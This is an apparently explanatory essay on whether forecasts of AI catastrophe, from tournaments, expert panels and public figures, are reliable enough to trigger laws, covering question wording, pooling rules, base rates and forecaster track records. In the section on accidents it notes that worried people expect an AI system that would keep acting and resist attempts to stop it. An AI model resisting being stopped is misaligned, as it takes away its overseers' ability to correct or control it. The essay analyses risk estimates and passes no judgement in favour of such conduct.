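The sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance of happening. They said that if it did happen, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, which would still be a twentieth of the worried group's final estimate.

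Good news would not close the gap either. The institute gives the example of a worried participant whose estimate is 25 percent and a question with a 20 percent chance of a reassuring answer. If the answer isn't reassuring, her estimate rises to 29.7 percent. If it is, her estimate drops to 6.2 percent, which is still more than fifty times the median sceptic's. At least half of each group had a question that was about this informative for them.

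Karger found more support for the idea that the groups differed about the long run. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with the sceptics giving a 90 percent chance and the worried group 88 percent. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also close. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause one of a wider set of disasters, including the death of half the population and a collapse in human wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40 percent.

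The two groups' answers were closer here, but the organisers had changed both the period and the outcome. If the sceptics' 30 percent risk were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2.7 percent would fall before 2100, more than twenty times the probability they gave for existential catastrophe in that period. So they must have expected most of the danger to come later, or to fall short of existential catastrophe. The worried group put at least half of its 40 percent in the first 77 years. A law that used the thousand-year question might get a consistent answer from both groups, but that answer would not help a regulator decide whether to stop a company this year.

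The last explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. They also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

### Disagreement about AI itself

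Since June 2025, the institute has run a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts drawn from highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers, the kinds of people a government would be likely to consult. The survey also includes superforecasters and members of the public, and part of the pay depends on accuracy.

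Most of the panel's questions concern AI progress and its effects on society rather than catastrophe. The answers show how much experts disagree even about these easier questions, which have precise definitions and will be resolved within a few years or decades. A quarter of the experts expect AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter expect them to bring in less than 10 percent.

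The researchers also asked for ranges, which let them separate each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. In a simple example, one expert thinks AI will assist with either 10 or 30 percent of work hours, and another thinks either 30 or 50 percent, with equal chances in each case. Each expert's possible outcomes lie 10 points from that expert's average, which gives a variance of 10², or 100. The two averages, 20 and 40, each lie 10 points from the joint average of 30, which adds another 100. The total variance is therefore 200, half from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

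Across all the questions that allowed forecasters to express uncertainty, 49 percent of the variation came from individual forecasters' own uncertainty and 51 percent from differences between forecasters. An official who consulted one expert and took full account of that expert's uncertainty would still, on average, miss about half of the variation.

Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the professions, and superforecasters broadly agreed with experts, though they expected slightly less progress. Together with the tournament's result, this suggests that groups can have much the same expectations about what AI will do in the next few years and still differ by a factor of eight about whether it will kill everyone. This fits what the sceptics and worried participants found when they looked for cruxes.

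### Public estimates in 2026

Public estimates have not drawn closer together since the tournament, which ended before the release of ChatGPT. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the estimates might have converged if the early disagreement came from a lack of evidence.

Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in autumn 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, which averages more than 1 percent per year. The tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, spread evenly to 2100, is about 0.005 percent per year, or roughly 200 times lower.

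Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, compares Hubinger's remark with forecasts from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project in which AI programs do the forecasting. The programs gave less than a 5 percent chance that AI would kill around a billion people by 2050. This conflicts with Hubinger's estimate, even though the two are about different events. Extinction within a decade would kill far more than a billion people before 2050, so anyone who accepted Hubinger's estimate would have to put the programs' figure above 10 percent.

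Other public figures are further apart. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists estimates of 99.99 percent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, said only that doom was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They don't all mean the same thing by doom, but that explains only part of the difference.

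Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position "in some circles", and that he doesn't know how worried he ought to be.

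### Who answers the question

People who agree to estimate the risk of extinction from AI are a self-selected group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example. Before a public event at Harvard University, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI at between 40 and 60 percent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 percent. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later, but people who attend an event about AI risk are also likely to be worried about it already.

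Selection probably raised the experts' estimates in the tournament too. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have taken the subject most seriously. If so, the tournament exaggerated how far experts in general disagree with superforecasters.

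But selection can also hide disagreement by leaving out sceptics. People who dismiss the idea of AI catastrophe have little reason to join a four-month tournament about it, and some sceptics, including LeCun, decline to give a probability.

It is also unclear whether the most knowledgeable people are the best ones to ask. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least worried. Perhaps learning about the dangers makes people worried, or perhaps people who are already worried are more likely to learn about them. Regulators would want a panel of safety researchers if they believed the first explanation, but would keep those researchers in the minority if they believed the second.

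The LEAP researchers tried to correct for selection by weighting responses so that the panel matched the experts on their original invitation list. Their main conclusions stayed the same. Weighting is good survey practice, but it can adjust only for traits that researchers can observe in people who don't reply, and these don't usually include an interest in catastrophic risk. Someone also has to choose which experts to invite. Readers of a survey can bear that limitation in mind, but it is much more serious in a legal trigger, because whoever chooses the panel could decide whether the law applies.

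### Ordinary disagreement

Governments pass laws on many subjects that scientists disagree about, so it would be unreasonable to ignore estimates of AI risk just because experts haven't reached a consensus. Forecasters in the tournament disagreed widely about nuclear war as well as AI. The middle 90 percent of their non-zero estimates for extinction from nuclear war spanned a factor of more than 5,000.

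For a trigger, though, the size of the disagreement matters, and so does whether anything will reduce it. Britain's two nuclear limits differ by a factor of 100, but the middle 90 percent of non-zero estimates for extinction from AI differ by a factor of nearly 400,000. Ordinary scientific disputes also tend to shrink as evidence comes in, but the sceptics and worried participants found no question resolving by 2030 that would close more than a small part of their gap. The institute has since checked 38 near-term questions from the tournament and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

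If the disagreement comes from different worldviews, both sides can be thoughtful and well informed. Karger points out that people who gave high estimates for one threat to humanity tended to give high estimates for others, which may reflect different views of how fragile the world is. Karger and colleagues also offer a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to prove them wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

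A law cannot make much use of forecasters' estimates if they reflect either worldviews or motivated reasoning. A legislature that adopts an estimate based on a worldview also adopts that worldview, and a company that has to stop training could fairly complain that it was being regulated according to somebody's general sense of how fragile civilisation is. The company would have a stronger complaint if the estimate reflected motivated reasoning.

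Some participants thought the disagreement mattered less than it seemed. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying is 1 percent or 25 percent. People who disagree about the probability may well support the same restrictions, and a legislature could enact those outright.

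## How wording and pooling change the number

A legislature that had chosen whom to ask would still have to decide how to ask them and how to combine their answers, and both choices change the result. In one experiment, the same people gave estimates that differed by a factor of several hundred thousand when the researchers changed how they asked.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Alongside the 2022 tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. When asked for percentages, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 percent from any cause and 2 percent from AI. Both figures were between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

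The organisers then asked the same group again, this time for answers in the form "1 in X". The new form listed eight or ten rare events with their known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was now 1 in 15 million from any cause and 1 in 30 million from AI, according to the tournament report as quoted by the blogger titotal in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

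Since 2 percent is 1 in 50, the new form cut the estimate for AI by a factor of 600,000. None of the examples the organisers have described was related to AI.

The forms differed in two ways, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the "1 in X" format and how much from the list of rare events. titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, in which people who are uncertain stay close to a number they have just seen. In one experiment, people gave higher estimates of how many African countries belong to the UN after a roulette wheel had landed on a high number. The lightning example could have lowered answers on one form in the same way, but asking for a percentage could also have raised answers on the other, because people mostly use percentages for chances of at least 1 percent.

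Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in an interview that when his team ran a follow-up with the least likely events removed from the list, several respondents chose the lowest probability left. They may judge small probabilities badly, or they may have meant only that the risk was very low, in which case the choice of events on the list determined their number.

People can also give high percentages out of modesty. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure there won't be one, so he says 5 percent. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

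Examples of rare events can make people's estimates more accurate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one case, and Karger doesn't know whether examples help on average.

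Advice on presenting risks to the public doesn't settle which form to use. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies, such as 5 people in every 10,000, over percentages for probabilities below 1 percent. But it warns against comparing risks in the "1 in X" format, because readers may focus on the larger number and think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500.

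When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, nobody had tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts already had considered views about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter agreed but pointed out that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still change the estimates enormously.

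A far smaller reduction than that could still change whether a law applies. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3 percent. If the second form reduced their answers by a factor of only six, which is a hundred thousandth of the factor for the public, the median would be 0.5 percent and a statute with a 1 percent limit would no longer apply.

Avital Morris, writing with the institute in 2023, observes that people tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks them to think about it, and then give it too much weight. It is an open question whether even good forecasters can tell 0.001 percent from 0.000001 percent. Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't, governments should treat the lower figure as if it were the higher one. The lower figure is 1 in 100 million, the annual limit Stuart Russell suggested for extinction risk, so enforcing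 his limit with forecasts would require people who can tell the two apart.

### Similar questions to AI researchers

The wording of a question affects experts' answers, even if nobody has tested them on this particular change of format. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they often gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question because they expected the wording to matter. Because the groups were chosen at random, large differences between their answers are unlikely to come from differences between the people in them.

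Each respondent saw one of three similar questions about extinction. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5 percent. Another asked for the probability of the same outcome happening because humans could not control advanced AI. This can't be more likely, since it excludes cases where people cause the outcome with AI they do control, yet the median answer was 10 percent. No individual respondent was inconsistent, since nobody saw both questions. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

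The wording had a larger effect on questions about when AI would overtake people. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For every occupation, rather than every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were more than sixty years apart in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

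Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions got different answers. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which might have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have pictured employers replacing everyone, although the question asked only whether they could.

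The form of the answer also changed the forecast. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought AI would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of reaching a milestone. The others gave the probability that AI would reach it within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For the question about tasks, the 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. That 17-year difference is larger than the change since the 2022 survey. The combined forecast had moved 13 years closer in that time, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

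Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. That is a sensible way to report a survey, but it doesn't make the middle figure more likely to be right than either of the others.

These answers are three years old. Katja Grace wrote in a reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", but the AI Impacts blog still listed none in January 2026. New answers would update the dates, but the gap between tasks and occupations has already persisted through two repetitions of the survey.

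### Which catastrophe, and in what future

Some changes of wording should change the answer because they change the event being estimated. The danger is that someone will quote the number without the definition. In the ninth round of the LEAP survey of AI experts, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the same panel gave two very different numbers for "AI catastrophe".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes estimates of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the median member of the public 35 percent.

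Another question asked about a global catastrophe from AI, again meaning the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The experts answered it for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Their medians were:

| Global catastrophe from AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
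|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same panel's estimate for 2050 is therefore 62, 5 or 1 percent, depending on the question. These estimates are consistent, because an accident that kills 50 people is far more likely than one that kills 800 million. The smaller event is close to what California law means by a catastrophic risk, although California's damage threshold is a hundred times lower. A rule triggered by a 10 percent chance of "AI catastrophe by 2050" would apply under a definition like California's but not under the forecasters', even if progress were rapid.

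A law that used the larger event would also need someone to estimate how likely each scenario is. Suppose two officials accept the experts' figures for 2050, which are 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid, and assume for simplicity that these are the only two scenarios. The first gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance, so her overall estimate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.8 percent. The second gives it an 80 percent chance and gets 4.2 percent. If the limit were 3 percent, they would disagree about whether the law applied, even though they agree about how dangerous each scenario would be.

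Published estimates use other definitions as well. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

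That is more than twenty times the probability the LEAP experts gave for a global catastrophe by 2030 with rapid progress. The MIT study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". The forecasters' definition of a global catastrophe requires about 800 times as many deaths, whereas a cyberattack that killed no one could meet the MIT definition through financial losses alone. The panels also differed, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

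Small details of a definition can also decide whether an event has happened. LEAP asked when the US, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

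### A question that its authors misdescribed

The first LEAP report, by Murphy and colleagues, originally said that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the experts had been given slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and had estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched what had happened. Two readers pointed out the difference, and the institute corrected the report.

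A forecaster who understood the question could give a very different answer from her own probability of rapid progress. Say she puts that probability at 10 percent. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20 percent to choose it by mistake if it isn't. The average share she expects is:

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%

Her best answer is therefore 27 percent, nearly three times her own probability of rapid progress, but a reader of the original report would have taken the 27 percent for that probability. The answer is 27 percent because LEAP scored the question by the square of the error, which rewards forecasting the average. If LEAP had used just the size of the error, it would have been 20 percent, the share she thinks most likely.

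The institute asked about the panel's votes because anyone can count them in 2030, even if people disagree about which scenario came true. A direct question about the speed of progress would have been closer to what readers wanted to know but much harder to score.

The mistake affected one of eighteen questions, and the institute says it made no large difference to the report's findings. But correcting the description could not show how the forecasters had read the question, which ran to three and a half pages, mostly about the scenarios. At least one superforecaster said he had misread it. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, so people who expected less progress could only choose it as the nearest fit. If a law had depended on the 23 percent figure, a company could reasonably have asked a court to reject it.

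### Three ways to combine five answers

Suppose five experts all understand the question and give probabilities of catastrophe of 0.001, 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 percent. These answers are invented, but they are no more spread out than those in the tournament. An official could combine them into one number in at least three common ways.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, which here is 1 percent.

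The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The five answers add up to 61.101 percent, and a fifth of that is about 12.2 percent.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. The official converts each answer to odds, multiplies the five together and takes the fifth root:

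(1/99,999 × 1/999 × 1/99 × 1/9 × 1/1)^(1/5) ≈ 1/155

Odds of 1 to 155 are a probability of 1 in 156, or about 0.64 percent. The five experts' pooled estimate is therefore 1, 12.2 or 0.64 percent, depending on the method. A law triggered by estimates above 1 percent would apply only if the official used the arithmetic mean.

The rules also respond differently when one expert changes her mind:

| Pooling rule | Original panel | Lowest answer falls to 1 in a billion | Highest answer rises to 99% |
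|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Arithmetic mean | 12.2% | 12.2% | 22% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.64% | 0.10% | 1.6% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the most worried expert, who contributes 10 of the 12.2 points in the original panel. Lowering the least worried expert's estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion barely changes the mean, because both numbers are close to zero. The same change cuts the geometric mean of odds by more than four-fifths, because that method works with ratios. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are.

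Each rule makes sense under a different assumption. If exactly one of the five experts is right, and the official has no idea which, the arithmetic mean is the correct probability for her to use. The geometric mean of odds suits someone who thinks of evidence as multiplying the odds, because if a discovery doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds double too. The median works well if some answers are likely to be careless or extreme. Experts also disagree about which assumption holds for AI catastrophe.

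A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other forecasts are, because the odds are multiplied together. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 tournament forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero, so the geometric mean for all 163 would be zero. An official could replace the zeros with a very small number, but the result would depend on which number she chose. If she used 1 in a trillion instead of 1 in a million, the pooled odds would fall by about 45 percent.

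The pooling rule also made a large difference in the AI Impacts survey. The median answer to the general extinction question, from 1,321 researchers, was 5 percent, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the mean of the same answers as 16.2 percent. The mean would therefore meet a 10 percent trigger, while the median would not. The two were closer for the audience at the Harvard event, where the mean was 50.5 percent and the median lay between 40 and 60 percent, because the answers were not bunched at the low end with a few very high ones.

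Whether two groups have moved closer together depends on how one measures the distance. When the tournament began, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 6 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.5 percent. By the end, the gap had fallen by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio had fallen only from 12 to 8. Karger says that anyone who cares only about the ratio wouldn't see much convergence.

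### Fixing the procedure by law

If a legislature wrote the whole procedure into the statute, including the form of the answer and the pooling rule, officials would all get the same number from the same answers. Companies would also know in advance how the government would calculate the number, and a court could check that officials had followed the procedure.

Governments already rely on fixed formulas of this kind. British law ties pensions and payments on some government bonds to price indexes. The Retail Prices Index usually shows higher inflation than the Consumer Prices Index, partly because it uses arithmetic means at a stage where the Consumer Prices Index mostly uses geometric ones. But the choice of average changes measured inflation by about a percentage point a year or less, and statisticians who disagree about it can examine the underlying shop prices. In the invented panel,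 the choice of rule changes the answer by a factor of 19, and there are no observations comparable to shop prices to examine.

Two legislatures could therefore consult the same experts in the same week, each follow its own fixed procedure, and reach opposite results. One might ask for percentages and take the mean, while the other asks for "1 in X" and takes the median. A company would then have to stop training in the first country but could continue in the second, and neither government could show that the other had made a mistake.

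The drafters would also have a good idea of the result before they chose the rule. The mean of the AI Impacts answers is 16.2 percent and the median is 5 percent, so a 10 percent trigger would be met only if the statute used the mean. A legislature might openly choose the mean because it thinks it should listen to the most worried experts when so much is at stake. That is a respectable judgement about how cautious to be, but it doesn't make 16.2 percent a better estimate of the risk than 5 percent.

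Panel members may also answer differently once a law depends on their answers. With the arithmetic mean, one member of a panel of 100 who answers 100 percent guarantees a pooled estimate of at least 1 percent. With the geometric mean of odds, one member who answers zero can bring the estimate down to zero, and if another answers 100 percent, the estimate is undefined. The median is much harder to manipulate, which is a good argument for using it in a statute. But two of the five experts in the invented panel could become certain of disaster without changing the official figure of 1 percent.

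Research may give legislatures better grounds for choosing at least the form of the question. Researchers can ask people about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, and see which form gives the most accurate answers. Karger said in 2024 that early results from one such experiment, with a few hundred people, favoured some forms over others, though he didn't know whether the finding would hold up. If it did, a legislature would have evidence it now lacks for preferring one form, but it would still have to assume that the form that works best for lightning also works best for AI. A good form may work by helping people use what they know about lightning deaths from years of news reports and similar accidents, and they have no such experience of extinction to draw on.

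## No base rate and no track record

There are no statistics on AI catastrophe like those on lightning deaths, so forecasters either look for past events that resemble it or ask people to trust them because they have predicted other things well.

### How a base rate gives a probability

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened. If 20 of the last 1,000 rockets of one type exploded at launch, the base rate is 2 percent, which is a sensible estimate for the next launch. The 1,000 launches are the reference class. An engineer could narrow the class to rockets with the newest engine, which would make the cases more alike but leave her fewer to count.

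The method works only if the next launch is exchangeable with the others, meaning that, before seeing the results, we have no reason to treat any one of them differently from the rest. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), a paper on combining experts' judgements, points out that a one-off event often has no suitable population of exchangeable events, "even as a thought experiment". In such cases its method is to ask the experts for the probability directly, as surveys about AI catastrophe do.

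Past events resemble the one being forecast to varying degrees. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 percent with the choice of past data, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. They quote Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who coined the term "superforecaster", on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had left before, but a forecaster could treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Each class has its own base rate, and a forecaster who chose a poor one would soon learn of the mistake.

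### Extinctions, revolutions and accidents

People have proposed at least three reference classes for AI catastrophe: extinctions of animal species, economic transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all three because none provides evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A few rough calculations show how much the choice matters even to someone who accepts one of these classes.

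A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its chance of dying out in any one century is about 1 in 10,000. The worried participants in the 2023 study were thinking instead of the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans. After people reached North America, about 70 percent of its genera of large mammals disappeared within a few thousand years. In Africa, where the animals had evolved alongside humans, about a fifth disappeared. Scientists still argue about how much of this was due to climate. The bigger problem is that forecasters would use the 70 percent figure only if they already believed that AI would affect humans the way humans affected mammoths, and they disagree about that.

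Economic transformations have never wiped out humanity, so the simple base rate is zero. Few people would conclude that the risk is zero, and a common way to avoid that conclusion is to use Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n cases, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next case at (s + 1)/(n + 2). This assumes that every possible rate was equally likely before any cases were observed. Someone who counts two earlier transformations, farming and industrialisation, gets (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25 percent. Someone who counts a hundred important inventions gets 1/102, or about 1 percent.

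| Reference class | Record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal species, per century | A typical species lasts a million years | 0.01% |
| Large mammals in Africa after humans evolved | About a fifth of genera lost | 20% |
| Large mammals in North America after humans arrived | About 70% of genera lost | 70% |
| Farming and industrialisation | No human extinction in 2 cases | 25% |
| A hundred important inventions | No human extinction in 100 cases | 1% |

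The highest estimate is 7,000 times the lowest, even though the arithmetic is correct in every row. The last two rows also suffer from survivorship bias. Humans can only look back on a history in which humanity survived, so they would count zero extinctions however dangerous the transformations had been.

Accidents are at least common enough to count. One of the deadliest, the 1975 failure of the Banqiao dam in China, killed around 200,000 people by the higher estimates. A global catastrophe, as the forecasters define it, would kill about 4,000 times as many. A flood also ends once the reservoir is empty, while the people most worried about AI expect a system that would keep acting and resist attempts to stop it.

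### Asteroids and terrorists

A good estimate is sometimes possible without a base rate. Nobody has seen a very large asteroid hit the Earth, but *Probing the Improbable* (2008) reports that experts put the annual probability of such an impact at about one in a billion.

Scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how quickly the frequency falls as the energy rises. They can extend this trend to impacts too rare for anyone to have seen. They also need to know how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists can use data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, to work out the energy needed to raise enough dust to darken the sky and destroy harvests around the world.

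Scientists can justify extending the trend so far because large and small asteroids obey the same laws of motion, and because they can check the result against old craters and the asteroids they see through telescopes. Without such support, it would be reckless. But this method gives only the probability of a collision, not of extinction. As titotal notes, nobody can reliably estimate whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid.

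titotal tried the same kind of extrapolation on terrorism, which looks promising because the data are so good. Researchers had compiled more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the number of deaths followed a power law. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor, so the data fall on a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. titotal extended the line until it reached the whole human population, and got a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction in the next 50 years.

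He advises readers not to take this number seriously. The attacks cover about three orders of magnitude, from a few deaths to a few thousand, and the line has to continue for seven more. A very slight downward curve could make the answer a thousand times lower. The exponent, which sets the line's slope, also ranged from 1.5 to 3 over the 50 years. Estimates based on those two values move apart by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32, with every tenfold increase in deaths. After seven such increases, they differ by a factor of roughly 30 billion.

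Terrorism also has no equivalent of the laws of motion. An attacker who wanted to kill everyone would need different weapons from one who kills ten people with a bomb, and data on bombings can't show whether he could get those weapons.

A similar study of deaths caused by AI would be even less useful. titotal argues that there have been too few such deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would probably imply a very low risk of extinction because it would describe past AI. People who worry about extinction are mostly worried about future systems. An asteroid in 2090 will behave like one in 1990, but an AI model from 2026 already differs greatly from one from 2022.

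### What the 2022 forecasts got right

If there are no data on the event itself, a legislature might rely on forecasters who have been right about other events. The 2022 tournament is the best test of this idea so far, because its participants also answered short-term questions.

By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting the parts of a question separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. On AI, both groups had expected too little. Four of the questions concerned three standard tests, of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and the date when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened:

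| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters have continued to make this error. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

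The experts' more accurate forecasts of AI progress don't show that their 3 percent for extinction deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, so they came closer on AI, where change was fast, and were further off on green technology, where progress was slower than either group had forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

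*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes how checking forecasts only after something extreme has happened discredits even the most skilful forecasters and favours those who habitually predict extremes. Someone who forecasts a stock market crash every January looks skilful in the year of the crash. Judging forecasters by the AI results alone would risk the same mistake. The remedy is to score every case, including the years when nothing happened. Governments would find this hard to remember after a deadly AI accident, when the people who had given the highest estimates would seem to have been right.

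Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than the educated members of the public who answered the same questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy and their beliefs about each of the long-term risks it examined. This result matters most for a law because officials would have had some reason to prefer the most accurate forecasters' estimates of extinction if those estimates had been mostly low or mostly high.

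This doesn't prove that skill at short-range forecasting is irrelevant to long-range forecasting. Thirty-eight questions are very few, and *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses a mathematical model of forecasting contests to show that even 100 are too few to reliably reveal differences in long-term accuracy. People who disagreed about extinction had also made similar forecasts for the next few years, so their accuracy on those questions could hardly differ. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, before the scoring, that the picture would probably be "muddy", because short-range questions about AI have little to do with how AI and its regulation will develop over 50 to 100 years.

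Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not occur. The no-change rule would also predict no AI catastrophe each year, and it would be right every year until one occurred.

Pooling helped more than expertise did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because some people guess too high and others too low, and their errors partly cancel. But pooling can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as both groups' low expectations of AI. On short-range questions, the result reveals a shared error, but if most forecasters are wrong about extinction in the same direction, nothing will reveal that their median is wrong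 too.

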